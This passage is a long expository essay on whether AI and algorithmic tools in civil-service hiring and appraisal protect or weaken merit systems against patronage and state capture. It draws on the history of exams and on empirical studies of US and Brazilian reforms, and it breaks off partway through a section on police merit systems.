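# AI in the hiring and evaluation of civil servants: does it protect or weaken merit systems?

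## How merit systems try to keep patronage out

Algorithmic selection in the civil service is the use of software to screen, interview, score or rank candidates for public jobs, or officials who already hold them. Some of this software applies fixed rules, some uses a model that has learned from past data, and some uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from text and can read applications, ask questions and write assessments. Governments in several countries now use such tools. Civil-service exams have a longer history, and states adopted them partly to make it harder for politicians and officials to give public jobs to their own people.

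Patronage means giving public jobs in return for political support or because of personal ties. *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service* (Maffucci, 2026) describes how, in the nineteenth-century United States, party supporters, friends and family got federal posts with little regard for qualifications, and the parties then took a predetermined share of their wages. A merit system is a set of rules for hiring and promoting officials on demonstrated ability, through open competition and with a right of review. It usually relies on a competitive exam, which is open to all qualified applicants and whose ranked results decide who gets the post or narrow the choice. The exam reduces discretion, the freedom of an official or politician to choose among candidates without following a published rule. Discretion can serve the public well, since a head of office who knows the work may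 choose better than an examiner would, but outsiders can rarely tell an honest personal judgement from a favour.

An exam therefore has to satisfy people who took no part in the decision, including the candidates who failed. Auditability is whether an independent party can reconstruct and check how a score or decision was reached. Contestability is whether a rejected candidate can learn the reasons, challenge them and get the decision changed. If an exam office keeps every script and mark sheet but refuses all complaints, its decisions are auditable but not contestable. Legitimacy has a normative sense, whether a procedure deserves acceptance, and a perceived sense, whether people accept it. These can differ, since people may trust a rigged exam until it is exposed, or distrust an honest one. Validity is a separate property, and means how well a selection score predicts performance in the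 job. A test of verse composition could keep out candidates who rely on connections and still select poor tax officials.

### Where the exams came from

Chinese dynasties used written exams to recruit new officials from the end of the sixth century, and the Song dynasty (960–1279) made them the main route to office. The historian De Weerdt (2022), in *The Chinese Civil Examinations*, traces this to the founders' wish to curb regional military commanders and powerful families. The founders did not aim for equal access, and candidates needed certificates of good family standing. According to *Song Dynasty China*, a teaching resource from Columbia University's Asia for Educators, the early emperors accepted missing some talented men as long as the system found good officials, but candidates wanted assurance that examiners would not favour people they knew. The number of candidates grew from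 under 30,000 early in the dynasty to about 400,000 by its end, while the number of posts stayed the same. In some prefectures the chance of passing fell to one in 333.

Britain adopted exams much later. In 1854 two senior officials, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, reported that government employment appealed to "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable", as quoted in Richard Willis's history of the exams. They proposed competitive tests. In a House of Lords debate on the report that March, recorded in Hansard, Parliament's official record, Earl Granville defended the idea by asking whether a father of three or four sons, offered one clerkship, would give it to the ablest or to the one least likely to succeed in open competition. Britain set up a Civil Service Commission in 1855, but according to the UK Civil Service's *Timeless values in an age of change* (2015), exams did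 not become the main way into the service until about 15 years after Northcote and Trevelyan's report.

In the United States, the push came in 1881, when a man who had failed to get a government post assassinated President James Garfield. In January 1883 Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which made competitive exams the rule for the jobs it covered. The act at first covered 10 percent of the 132,000 federal employees, according to the US National Archives' *Pendleton Act (1883)*. Maffucci puts the share at roughly 90 percent by the 1950s.

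### The exam, step by step

The authority begins by publishing what the post requires, what the exam will cover and how the marks add up, before it knows who will apply. Otherwise a minister could wait to see the applicants and then set requirements to match a friend's son. The Pendleton Act (text at the National Archives) requires exams to be "practical in their character" and to relate as far as possible to the duties of the post. An irrelevant test can also give favoured candidates an advantage if they happen to have studied for it.

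Applications then open to everyone who meets the criteria, so sponsors can no longer decide who may compete. Local officials in the Northern Song, the dynasty's first half, had held that power through recommendations. *Elite Capture, Meritocracy and Social Stability* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) finds that ending this power and making exam scripts anonymous raised the share of commoners among successful candidates. The American law barred anyone involved in an exam or appointment from considering a recommendation from a senator or representative, except on the applicant's character or residence.

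All candidates answer the same questions under the same conditions, so examiners cannot ask a friend easier ones. If the exam paper stays secret, friends also get no advance warning. The Pendleton Act made it a crime to pass a candidate secret information that would help or hurt anyone's chances. Chinese authorities relied on physical control. In an 1854 debate recorded in Hansard, Lord Monteagle, a former Chancellor of the Exchequer who opposed the British plan, read out a missionary's account of officials searching candidates for hidden papers and soldiers guarding them in several thousand small cells. The missionary added that candidates still bribed the police and that some wrote essays for their companions.

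Anonymous marking is meant to stop examiners from favouring candidates whose names they recognise. The Song government replaced names with numbers and had clerks recopy every script so that examiners could not identify candidates by their handwriting. Asia for Educators describes the practice as a way to raise candidates' confidence in the examiners' objectivity, so it served perceived legitimacy as much as fairness. A candidate and an examiner could still get around it by agreeing on a phrase in advance, because the clerks copied the wording exactly.

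The next safeguard is to rank the candidates. Suppose 200 people pass a test for five posts. If the test is only pass or fail, the minister can appoint any five of them, so party loyalists need only a passing mark. If all 200 are ranked by their marks, everyone can see when the minister appoints the person in 150th place. De Weerdt writes that under the Song dynasty, the highest posts went to those who ranked highest.

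A ranked list makes an odd choice visible but doesn't prevent it, so merit systems also limit who may be chosen from the list. The Pendleton Act required selection "from among those graded highest", so the appointing officer had some choice among the top candidates but could not pick from the bottom. The officer had to notify the commission in writing of each person selected, and of anyone rejected after the probation period. If a family already had two or more members in the covered grades, no other member could be appointed, even one with the top mark. The Act also allowed other departures from rank order. It divided the Washington jobs among the states by population and kept an existing preference for former soldiers and sailors. Such preferences favour a published category rather than a particular person, though a government could define the category to suit its supporters.

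The last step is appeal, which catches favours and errors that got through earlier steps, provided candidates can see the reasons for their marks and someone has the power to correct them. The American law did much more to help officials audit exams than to help candidates contest their marks. The commission kept exam records and could investigate examiners, and corruptly giving a false mark was punishable by a fine of 100 to 1,000 dollars, ten days to a year in prison, or both. But the Act did not set out how a candidate could get a mark changed.

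### What an exam leaves open

The simplest way around an exam is to fill a job without one, which governments may lawfully do for exempt posts. In 1883, the Pendleton Act's new rules left out nine in ten federal jobs. They excluded labourers and, in general, people whom the president nominated for Senate confirmation. *The Imperial Control over the Power of Election of Civil Officials* (Huang, 2023) describes how Chinese emperors from the late Tang dynasty onwards sometimes conferred the top degree by special grace. A greater limit on the exam's reach was that, as De Weerdt notes, inherited and purchased titles and offices came to outnumber those that exam graduates obtained as competition grew. A strict exam may therefore still govern only a minority of appointments. The Pendleton Act made exceptions to its basic rules public by requiring the commission to list them, with reasons, in its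 annual reports.

Patronage can also return through the people who run the exam. Monteagle called the British plan "a transfer of the whole patronage of the Crown to three irresponsible gentlemen", meaning that nobody could call them to account. Whoever controls the examiners controls every later step, so an exam board is an obvious target for state capture, in which a party, ruler, firm or network controls public institutions and bends their rules to its own benefit. Congress allowed no more than two of the three American commissioners to belong to the same party, but it also let the president remove any of them. Evidence from the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) suggests that the risk is real. *Favoritism in Meritocracy* finds that candidates from the same prefecture or province as the grand secretaries, top officials of the central government, were more likely to get a higher tier of degree in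 the final palace exam.

Critics also complained that exams measure too little. Monteagle thought an exam would measure a young man's learning on one day and miss his industry, discretion and moral character. *The Politics of Higher Education* (Chu, 2020) recounts that Song officials had made nearly the same complaint eight centuries earlier, and that the reformer Fan Zhongyan proposed in 1044 that prefectures and counties observe students' conduct in school and recommend candidates. This might well improve validity, but it also returns the choice to local officials, who can favor their friends. Interviews, references and probation raise the same difficulty today. Even Granville, who defended exams, wanted heads of office to keep the power to look elsewhere when the public need required it.

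### Software in the examiner's place

A fixed-rule ranking program is the closest thing to the old mark sheet. An agency might count the written test for 70 percent and points for experience for 30 percent. The program adds up the marks and sorts the names, and anyone with the weights and the inputs can redo the calculation. It replaces the clerks who compiled the ranked list but leaves the other steps unchanged.

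Developers train some hiring models on records of earlier applicants or employees, each with an outcome such as "hired" or a later performance rating. The model predicts that outcome from a person's characteristics, so new applicants score well if they resemble people who did well before. It replaces the human marker and partly replaces the published criteria, because its weights come from the data. If managers hired their relatives in the past, those hires count as successes in the data. The OECD's *AI in civil service reform* warns that such systems may build past human decisions into their algorithms. It adds that most public administrations lack strong data on their workforce, job demands and individual performance, which a good model would need.

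An LLM can score a written application against the job's criteria, replacing the human marker, or summarise it for a marker, who may then judge the summary without opening the application. The LLM can also give reasons for a score that read like an examiner's comments, but they may not describe how it arrived at the score. Marking is anonymous only if someone removes the applicant's name first, and even then a CV shows schools, employers and perhaps a home town.

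AI interviewers question candidates and score their answers. The OECD reports that candidates for some junior roles at the British tax authority record answers to six questions, and a tool scores them. The Swedish municipality of Upplands-Bro has used an interview robot that leaves out age, sex, clothing and looks. Using six fixed questions preserves the rule that everyone sits the same exam, but making up follow-up questions from each answer does not, at least in the traditional sense. Software might even improve anonymity, since a human interviewer can hardly avoid knowing who the candidate is.

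The remaining form is software that uses records of serving officials' work to score their performance for managers. It has no exact counterpart in an entrance exam. The software assists or replaces the superior's report, and where promotion depends on scores, it also produces the ranked list. In 1854 Monteagle asked who could judge a clerk's claim to promotion except those who had experience of his conduct in office. Appraisal software uses records instead of that experience, but the OECD cautions that performance is very hard to assess objectively and consistently across teams and organisations.

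None of these tools comes with an appeal process, so an agency has to provide one, and whoever hears the appeal needs something to examine. The OECD observes that the more complex AI systems become, the less people can understand and explain them, while merit-based recruitment depends on employees and employers knowing the reasons for an appointment decision. Software could hide names more reliably than Song clerks did and ask 400,000 people the same question. It could also move the actual criteria from the published notice into a model that only its vendor can inspect. The evidence therefore needs to show which of the exam's steps remain in place when software does the work.

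## Theory: does an algorithm remove discretion or move it?

When software replaces a selection panel, the panel's members lose their freedom to choose among candidates. Some theorists argue that this removes most opportunities for favouritism. Others argue that the freedom passes to whoever designs, buys and updates the software. Both groups accept that people still decide what the software should look for, but they disagree about whether outsiders can check those decisions more easily than a panel's.

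### The same rule for everyone

When officials have personal discretion, they can treat people in the same position differently even if nobody takes a bribe. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials awarded student grants before computers arrived. If a shopkeeper kept poor accounts, an official estimated the family's income. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. An official with that much freedom could also have helped a friend without anyone noticing.

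Software removes this kind of variation. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains that automation requires an institution to set its criteria in advance and then applies them the same way every time. A candidate's score no longer depends on how strict the panel is. Lobbying is also harder without a panel. A candidate's uncle may know someone on an interview board, but to influence a scoring program he has to find someone who can change it, and the change may affect other candidates too.

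In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued more generally that officials turn to numbers and fixed calculation largely because outsiders distrust their judgement. A secure elite can ask people to accept its judgement, but an office under attack needs a method that leaves as little as possible to the person applying it. Porter called this ideal mechanical objectivity. Ranked exam lists and simple scoring programs both have it, since they let an agency refuse a minister's nephew by pointing to a number. But mechanical objectivity doesn't guarantee validity, because people can follow a badly chosen rule perfectly.

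Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make unfair selection easier to prove. A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know the reasons for a choice. With a trained model, investigators can examine two programs. The "trainer" takes past data and a stated objective, such as sales revenue, and produces the "screener", which scores new applicants. Investigators can find out which data went into the trainer and what objective it maximised. They can also change one feature of an application, run the screener again and see whether the score changes. They cannot repeat a panel interview in this way, because the panel would remember the candidate. If managers override the scores, a proper record will show where they did so.

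Kleinberg and colleagues accept that investigators can't tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code and have to run it. They therefore want the law to require developers to store every component, including the training data, and open it to examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They write about American discrimination law, and patronage adds another difficulty, because personnel files often record an applicant's sex but rarely record whose election campaign the applicant worked on.

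### The choices that remain

Bovens and Zouridis also set out an early version of the opposing argument. The Dutch grants office began to mechanise its work in the mid-1960s, and each new use of the computer pushed it to formalise more of the assessment. In some large agencies, the officials who dealt with individual clients eventually disappeared. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy, in which system analysts and software designers are the key actors. They thought the technology had almost perfected the implementation of the law, but they worried about control. Superiors' signatures, objection procedures and administrative courts had developed to restrain the official at the counter, and it was unclear what would restrain the designers.

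In hiring, an algorithm's designers first choose what counts as success. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of police recruitment, where some officers make many arrests and others are good at building rapport with the community. A model that predicts arrests will rank applicants likely to make many arrests highest, and gradually change the character of the force. A minister could therefore change the sort of officer who is hired by choosing which outcome the model predicts, without intervening in any individual application.

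Designers then choose which past employees to include in the data and which facts about them the trainer may use. An employer might collect rankings of four-year colleges but not of two-year colleges, which would leave the model with little information that could count in favor of applicants from two-year colleges. Designers could also select the training data to make a disliked group's record look bad. A statistical procedure then determines how much weight each predictor gets. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore see the danger in the human choices made before the calculation.

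An LLM moves some of these choices into the prompt and the vendor's model. An agency will often buy a finished model and write a prompt, which tells the model what to look for. Adding a line about "commitment to the government's programme" would take a few seconds and affect every applicant. The vendor may also replace the model with a newer version between recruitment rounds, and identical applications could then get different scores even though no official had decided to change the scoring.

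Even turning a published rule into code takes judgement. Where a policy is vague, programmers may fill the gap themselves and so take over the authority to define it, according to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*. Suppose a job notice requires "relevant administrative experience" and somebody has to decide whether running a party's district office counts. Dozens of hiring panels would probably not all agree, but a programmer answers the question once for everyone, perhaps without noticing that it is political. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that AI in city government changes how discretion is organised more than whether it exists, and may shift it to where fewer people can see it.

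Moving decisions from many people to a few also has a downside. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, build on the idea that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. If AI replaces much of that variety, they argue, a bureaucracy may become less able to resist extreme policies, including lawfully adopted ones. In their view, gaps in responsibility come from design decisions, and a well-designed system could make a bureaucracy more transparent. They would accept AI where humans are clearly accountable and staff can verify that the system works, but would keep it out wherever it weakens either the faithful execution of the law or the long-term capacity of the state.

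Some of the discretion that algorithms remove is useful. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated assessment for home care that included a field for foot problems. The assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. A hiring form can likewise have no place for the most important fact about an applicant with an unusual career.

### Capturing a decision and capturing a rule

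State capture can reach the people who design or supply the software just as it can reach an exam board. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, in *Seize the state, seize the day*, used the term to describe how some firms in post-communist countries shaped the rules of the game to their own advantage. Hellman and Kaufmann later told a South African inquiry, in *State Capture in Transition*, that capture means shaping how laws, policies and regulations are formed by giving illicit private gains to public officials. Administrative corruption, by contrast, alters how officials apply the rules. A firm that pays a politician for an exemption from a regulation commits administrative corruption, while one that pays to have the regulation rewritten captures the state, whatever the size of the bribe.

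Bribing an interviewer corrupts one decision, but altering the scoring formula changes the rule itself, and honest officials then deliver the favour without knowing it. The distinction is less clear when the published criteria stay the same and only the code departs from them. Formally, that breaks the rules, but it works like a rule because it affects every applicant.

Hellman and his co-authors saw firms as the captors, but later work puts more weight on politicians. Dávid-Barrett (2023), in *State capture and development*, describes "politics-led" capture, in which rulers appoint allies to the civil service and regulatory bodies and disable the institutions that should hold them to account. *The political economy of state capture in central Europe* uses the phrase "party state capture" for attempts in Hungary and Poland to restore a political monopoly. A ruling party that controls a selection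 algorithm may not need to hide anything, because it can have a loyal board lawfully adopt "commitment to national development" as a criterion. Hellman and Kaufmann point out that capture is often legal, because the people in power decide what the law permits.

Insiders usually want something narrower, such as jobs for relatives, old classmates or people who pay. An analyst or personnel manager can arrange this without a change in the law and needs only access to the model's weights or prompt. They have as much reason to deceive the minister as the public. Candidates from the same province as a Ming grand secretary may have benefited from similar favoritism.

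A supplier may not care who gets the jobs, but it wants to keep the contract, and it may hold the code, the logs and the power to issue updates. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a system a government depends on could be used for blackmail or ransom, and that a provider can go bankrupt or lose interest. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026), a paper for the Maxim Institute, a New Zealand think tank, proposes that contracts include inspection rights, so that the state can check the system for itself, and model portability, so that it can move the model and its data to another provider.

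These interests can combine. Ismail (2025), in *Varieties of state capture*, recounts how South Africa's president Jacob Zuma appointed Tom Moyane to run the revenue service. Backers of a radical restructuring of the service then justified it partly with an efficiency report from the consulting firm Bain, and Moyane dismissed senior managers who might have resisted it. Two commissions of inquiry later found the restructuring unnecessary. The case did not involve algorithms, but a government that replaced independent panels with a friendly vendor's software could also present the change as an efficiency measure.

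### When every agency uses the same tool

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a field of identical crops. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens and the shared algorithm is better than any one employer's judgement.

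In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each can rank candidates using a human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those of the other employer's evaluator, or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second employer to choose hires from the same ranking as the first, with the same errors, whereas if both used human evaluators it would have an independent ranking. When the algorithm is only somewhat more accurate, losing that independent ranking can lower the overall quality of the hires by more than the extra accuracy raises it.

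The proof is short. Write $U_A$ or $U_H$ for the expected quality of the first employer's hire, depending on whether that employer used the algorithm or a human. Write $U_{AH}$ for the second employer's hire when the first used the algorithm and the second a human, and so on. Under mild conditions there is a level of accuracy, higher than the humans', at which an employer whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the two methods:

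$$U_A + U_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH}$$

The left side is also the total quality of the two hires when both employers use the algorithm. If both used humans, the total would be $U_H + U_{HH}$. This is larger because $U_{HH}$ exceeds $U_{AH}$. The second employer does better when the first is less accurate, and so more likely to leave the best candidate behind. With a slightly more accurate algorithm, each employer strictly prefers to adopt it whatever the other does, but both end up with worse hires on average than if both had used humans. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would avoid the problem, since two employers with a perfect ranking would hire the two best people.

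The size of the loss is less clear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on it for one class of hiring markets and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But that finding is about the total quality of matches, and a rejected applicant has a different complaint. An applicant turned down by one panel over a two-year gap in a CV can try another agency, but that won't help if every agency uses a model that marks down such gaps. Government is also the only employer for many kinds of work, so someone who wants to be a tax inspector or a diplomat can't easily apply elsewhere.

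A national civil-service exam has the same defect, because the whole service rejects the same people on the basis of one paper and one mark sheet. Software therefore adds little monoculture where it replaces a central exam, but much more where it replaces hundreds of separate panels or where private employers have bought the same product. Exam candidates can at least study the syllabus and try again, which is hard for applicants screened by software if nobody knows that it penalises career gaps. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a committee that has made its first hire may do better to rank the remaining candidates afresh than to take the next name on its list. Agencies could therefore partly remedy the defect by filling some posts from a second, independent ranking.

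### A hidden bonus for one applicant in ten

An example helps to compare a captured algorithm with captured panels. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for 500 posts, their scores follow a normal distribution, and the top 500 get the jobs. One applicant in ten belongs to a favoured group, perhaps a party's youth wing, whose members are on average as good as the rest. In an honest round they would win about 50 posts. Now suppose someone adds 0.3 standard deviations to each of their scores, which is 30 marks on a test with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The group then wins about 84 posts.

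No single applicant can see the effect of the bonus. The pass mark rises only from about 664 to 668. An outsider who scored 666 has lost a job because of the bonus, but knows only that she narrowly missed, as many people do in any round. More than 900 of the 1,000 favoured applicants also fail, so the group doesn't look especially privileged. The other 9,000 applicants lose about 34 posts to the bonus, or roughly one for every 270 people.

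An auditor with all the records sees much more. About 8.4 percent of the favoured group passed, against 4.6 percent of everyone else. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of roughly 0.7 percentage points (the standard error). The actual gap of 3.8 points is about five times as large, and would stand out even if the auditor had tested thousands of traits.

The number of posts also matters, as the same calculation shows for smaller and larger rounds:

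| Posts for 10,000 applicants | Favoured group's posts, honest round | Favoured group's posts, with bonus | Pass rates, favoured and others | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 19 | 1.9% and 0.9% | 3.1 |
| 500 | 50 | 84 | 8.4% and 4.6% | 5.1 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 283 | 28.3% and 19.1% | 6.9 |

The same bonus roughly doubles the favoured group's chances when posts are very scarce, but the smaller number of hires makes the advantage harder to detect. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, prove a related result for public services that agencies allocate strictly by rank, where the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as the resource becomes scarcer. A small hidden advantage may therefore matter most, and be hardest to detect statistically, in hiring for the most sought-after posts.

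The auditor also has to test the right trait. Suppose party membership is not on file, so the auditor compares home districts instead. In one district with 1,000 applicants, 20 percent belong to the favoured group, compared with about 9 percent elsewhere. The district's pass rate would be only about 0.4 percentage points above the rest, or half a standard error, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

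Even the large gap doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since an honest exam would give the same figures if the favoured applicants really were 0.3 standard deviations better. Rerunning the software, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, helps to find the cause. If the auditor changes only the party field on a copy of an application and the score jumps by 30 marks, the software is rewarding party. A careful cheat would instead reward something that goes with party, such as attendance at a particular summer school, and the auditor would have to think of changing that.

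Now suppose 50 separate panels do the same work, each choosing 10 people from 200 applicants. If one panel gives the favoured group a 30-mark bonus, the group gains less than one extra post on average. To gain all 34 extra posts, the party has to win over all 50 panels. If each approach carries a 5 percent risk that somebody reports it, the chance of at least one report is about 92 percent. With a single algorithm, the party makes one approach and the risk stays at 5 percent. With panels, the party could instead take full control of four and give all 40 of their posts to its own people, but rejected candidates would probably notice that all ten of a panel's winners belonged to the same youth wing.

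Panels are harder to capture as a group, but subtle favouritism on a panel is also harder to prove. A bonus on one panel produces a gap of less than one standard error. Pooling the results of all 50 would show the same gap of five standard errors as before, but only if the panels had kept comparable marks, and many keep little more than a list of names. An algorithm is therefore easier to capture, but its favouritism is also easier to detect if someone checks.

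### Who sets the criteria, holds the records and runs the tests

Whether anyone can detect a captured algorithm depends partly on who sets the criteria. If an independent commission publishes the outcome, the weights and any prompt before applications open, a party that wants to change them must do so publicly. If a minister or vendor can change them quietly between rounds, the 50 panels are probably safer. Ismail argues that capture is easier to detect where institutions work through formal rules, because the captors have to alter those rules. Where informal ties between elites matter more, the captors can bypass the institution. In such a country, a well-run algorithm might score every applicant fairly while the important posts were exempted from its use.

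The records have to include the applications, scores, overrides, model version and every change to the criteria, and the state needs its own access to them. A vendor that runs an LLM on its own servers may retire the version that scored last year's candidates, and then nobody can repeat the test. Anonymous marking creates another problem, because auditors need to know the trait that markers must not see. A separate body could hold that information and link it to the results afterwards. There may be no reliable list of personal and party ties, in which case auditors would have to rely on rerunning the software and checking who changed it.

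Finally, the people who run the tests have to be independent of the captor. Dávid-Barrett describes how rulers cut the budget of the national audit office, put allies in charge of it and suppress its reports. Finding a gap of five standard errors doesn't protect candidates if the only auditor answers to the minister who ordered the bonus. Giving opposition parties, unions, researchers and rejected candidates some right to test would restore part of the safety of having 50 panels, since a captor would again have many people to silence. The political setting also matters. Hellman and Kaufmann found much less state capture in post-communist countries with stronger civil liberties, at any given pace of economic reform. Ismail likewise finds that the media and civil society can expose capture more easily in democracies, while in authoritarian states those who try may face arrest or violence.

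## What past exam reforms did to patronage and performance

Economists who studied governments that replaced patronage with exams or other rules found that the reforms usually made officials' careers depend less on politics, but didn't always make government offices work better. Other research has measured patronage itself. Auditors looking for political favouritism rarely have a list of party supporters, but Brazil's electoral authority records the tax numbers of people who stand for local councils or donate to local campaigns. In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020) used these numbers to match about two million party supporters to employment records for the whole public sector from 1997 to 2014. They could see which supporters got public jobs and whether those jobs required an exam.

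### Jobs for the winner's supporters in Brazil

Supporters of a winning party may differ from supporters of a losing party in ways that affect their careers. Colonnelli and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, comparing the winner's supporters with the runner-up's in mayoral elections decided by less than five percentage points, where chance largely determined the result. The two groups had very similar careers before the election. Over the next four years, 22.5 percent of the runner-up's supporters held a public job, and the share was 10.5 percentage points higher among the winner's supporters.

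About 70 percent of public jobs in Brazil require a written and oral exam specific to the job. Mayors may fill some managerial and assistant posts without an exam, and they may hire temporary staff to meet an exceptional need. Prosecutors accused one mayor of illegally hiring 574 teachers on temporary contracts. Supporting the winning mayoral candidate raised a person's chance of holding an exam-exempt post by 106 percent, compared with 21 percent for a post that requires an exam. Exempt posts account for about two-thirds of the total effect, although they are a minority of public jobs. The winner's supporters had no advantage in state or federal jobs, which mayors do not control.

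Fraud may explain part of the 21 percent effect in exam posts. People have leaked answer sheets before exams, swapped individual scripts afterwards or changed the list of winners, but Colonnelli and colleagues could not measure how often this happens. Part of the effect may also arise because the new mayor's supporters were keener to apply. If exempt posts had shown the same 21 percent effect, the winner's supporters would have had an advantage of just under 5 points instead of 10.5. This is a rough and probably optimistic guide to what extending the exam to them could achieve, since a mayor with no exempt posts to give away would have more reason to rig the exams.

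The evidence mostly counts against the idea that mayors preferred supporters for respectable reasons, such as shared goals or better knowledge of their abilities. Supporters who had recently switched parties benefited almost as much as loyal ones, and supporters of the same party in neighbouring towns gained nothing. The advantage was larger for council candidates who brought in more votes and for donors who gave more money. When the party lost the next election, its supporters' public employment fell sharply, which would be surprising if the mayor had hired them for talents that everyone could see by then.

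Less competent supporters gained more. Winning raised the chance of holding a graduate-level job by 5.4 points for council candidates who had the necessary education and by 6.9 points for those who did not. Among candidates who had worked in the private sector, the top third of earners gained 38 percent less than the bottom third. Earnings are an imperfect measure of competence, and Colonnelli and colleagues did not measure job performance. They cite separate research finding that pupils' test scores in Brazilian municipalities fell after the ruling party changed, as less competent staff replaced those who had left.

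### Exams and exempt posts in American customs houses

Exempt posts in Brazil are often different jobs from those with exams, so comparing them doesn't show how an office changes when it adopts an exam. The Pendleton Act of 1883 allows a more direct test. It required exams in the 11 American customs districts with at least 50 employees, while smaller districts could keep hiring as before. In *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, Moreira and Pérez (2024) compared how the large and small districts changed over the same years. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all districts equally, such as a national recession. It assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path without the exam requirement. They had done so before 1883, and no district seems to have cut staff to stay below the cutoff.

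Reformers had high hopes for the customs service, which collected more than half of federal revenue. In 1877 an official commission reported that collecting a dollar of duty cost far more in the United States than in England, France or Germany, and blamed patronage. At the port of New York, some clerks did no work, and some employees copied the weights marked on packages instead of weighing them.

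The exams did change who worked there. Moreira and Pérez traced employees in earlier population censuses and found that new hires in exam posts were 9 percentage points more likely to have had a professional occupation, such as accountancy, and 11 points less likely to have had an unskilled occupation or none. Before the reform, fewer than one in ten new hires had come from a profession. The exams tested practical skills, such as bookkeeping for clerks and measurement for gaugers, so the change in hiring probably made the staff better qualified for their work.

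Employees also stayed longer. The share who left within two years fell by 12.6 percentage points, or 27 percent, almost entirely because fewer people lost or left their jobs after the presidency changed parties. The act did not give them tenure, and the Civil Service Commission, which ran the exams, said that the power to dismiss people for partisan reasons "remains unchanged". But politicians had less reason to dismiss a clerk because they could no longer simply give the vacancy to a friend.

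Better-qualified and more experienced staff did not clearly make the districts more cost-effective. Moreira and Pérez found no significant change in expenses, revenue or revenue per dollar spent. Their estimates rule out a fall in expenses of more than 17 percent and a rise in revenue of more than 21 percent, so a moderate improvement is possible, but not the saving of about a quarter that the Civil Service Commission claimed. Revenue per dollar is also an incomplete measure, because an office that stopped overcharging honest importers would have improved while collecting less.

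Part of the explanation is that the act exempted posts paying less than $900 a year. Before the reform, fewer than 15 percent of employees in the large districts worked in posts that would remain exempt. The reform raised this share by 18 percentage points, and by 26 points among new hires. The whole increase came from posts paying less than $900. The number of people in exempt posts rose by 62 percent, while the number in exam posts fell by around 20 percent, though the second estimate is less certain. In Burlington, Vermont, 21 posts required an exam when a new head of office took over under President Cleveland, but only three did by March 1888. The Civil Service Commission complained that customs offices could take employees out of the exam system by lowering their pay or changing their job titles.

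The low-paid staff had weaker professional backgrounds, so this growth probably offset some of the benefit of the exams. The reform also exempted the collectors of customs, who ran the districts, so politicians continued to choose them. Moreira and Pérez find some evidence that the choice of collector affected results, based partly on districts where a collector died in office. They consider the reform's incomplete reach the main reason for its partial success. They also checked whether the benefits took time to appear, but found little effect even after 20 years.

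### Why the post office did better

The Pendleton Act also applied to large post offices, where it had a clearer effect. Its rules reached 23 large cities in 1883 and another 556 in 1893. In *Strengthening State Capacity*, Aneja and Xu (2024) compared post offices that came under the rules with those not yet covered, before and after each expansion. They measured performance mainly by the number of letters an office sent to the wrong place. Clerks on the mail trains, who belonged to a separate branch of the service, recorded these errors, so a postmaster could not easily hide them.

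Aneja and Xu found in a May 2023 draft that errors at reformed post offices fell by 15 to 20 percent. The drop was roughly 20 percent in the published version, according to the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024). The offices also handled more mail per carrier. Unlike the customs districts, they had no exemptions for clerks or carriers, so a postmaster could not make room for a party worker by creating a lower-paid job.

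The exams apparently improved the post office by reducing turnover rather than by choosing better people. Aneja and Xu found little change in the backgrounds of those it hired. Before the reform, many clerks and carriers left around each presidential election. The reform reduced these departures, both among workers hired before the exams began and among those hired after, and errors fell most in election years. Sorting mail quickly and correctly takes practice, which an office loses when it replaces its sorters every four years.

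Aneja and Xu write that the law protected employees from political dismissal, whereas Moreira and Pérez stress that it left the power of dismissal in place. Ornaghi (2019) notes in *Civil Service Reforms* that protection from partisan dismissal existed by the end of the 1890s. Some of the improvement after the 1893 expansion may therefore be due to job protection that the first customs employees under the law lacked.

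The results are less contradictory than they look. Aneja and Xu point out that their estimate lies within the customs study's margin of error. With only 11 reformed districts, Moreira and Pérez could easily have missed an improvement of this size. The measures also differ, since a misdirected letter is usually somebody's mistake, while customs revenue depends partly on trade and tariffs.

### Protection from dismissal and from favour

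Ornaghi offers further evidence from American police departments that job security matters more than selection. Several states required towns above a certain population to hire and promote police officers by exam, under a semi-independent commission, and to dismiss them only for just cause. In smaller towns, mayors could usually hire and fire as they liked. Ornaghi compared towns just above and just below the population threshold after the 1970 census. Over the next ten years, crime rates were 45 percent lower in the towns that had to adopt the merit system. Most of the difference was in property crime.

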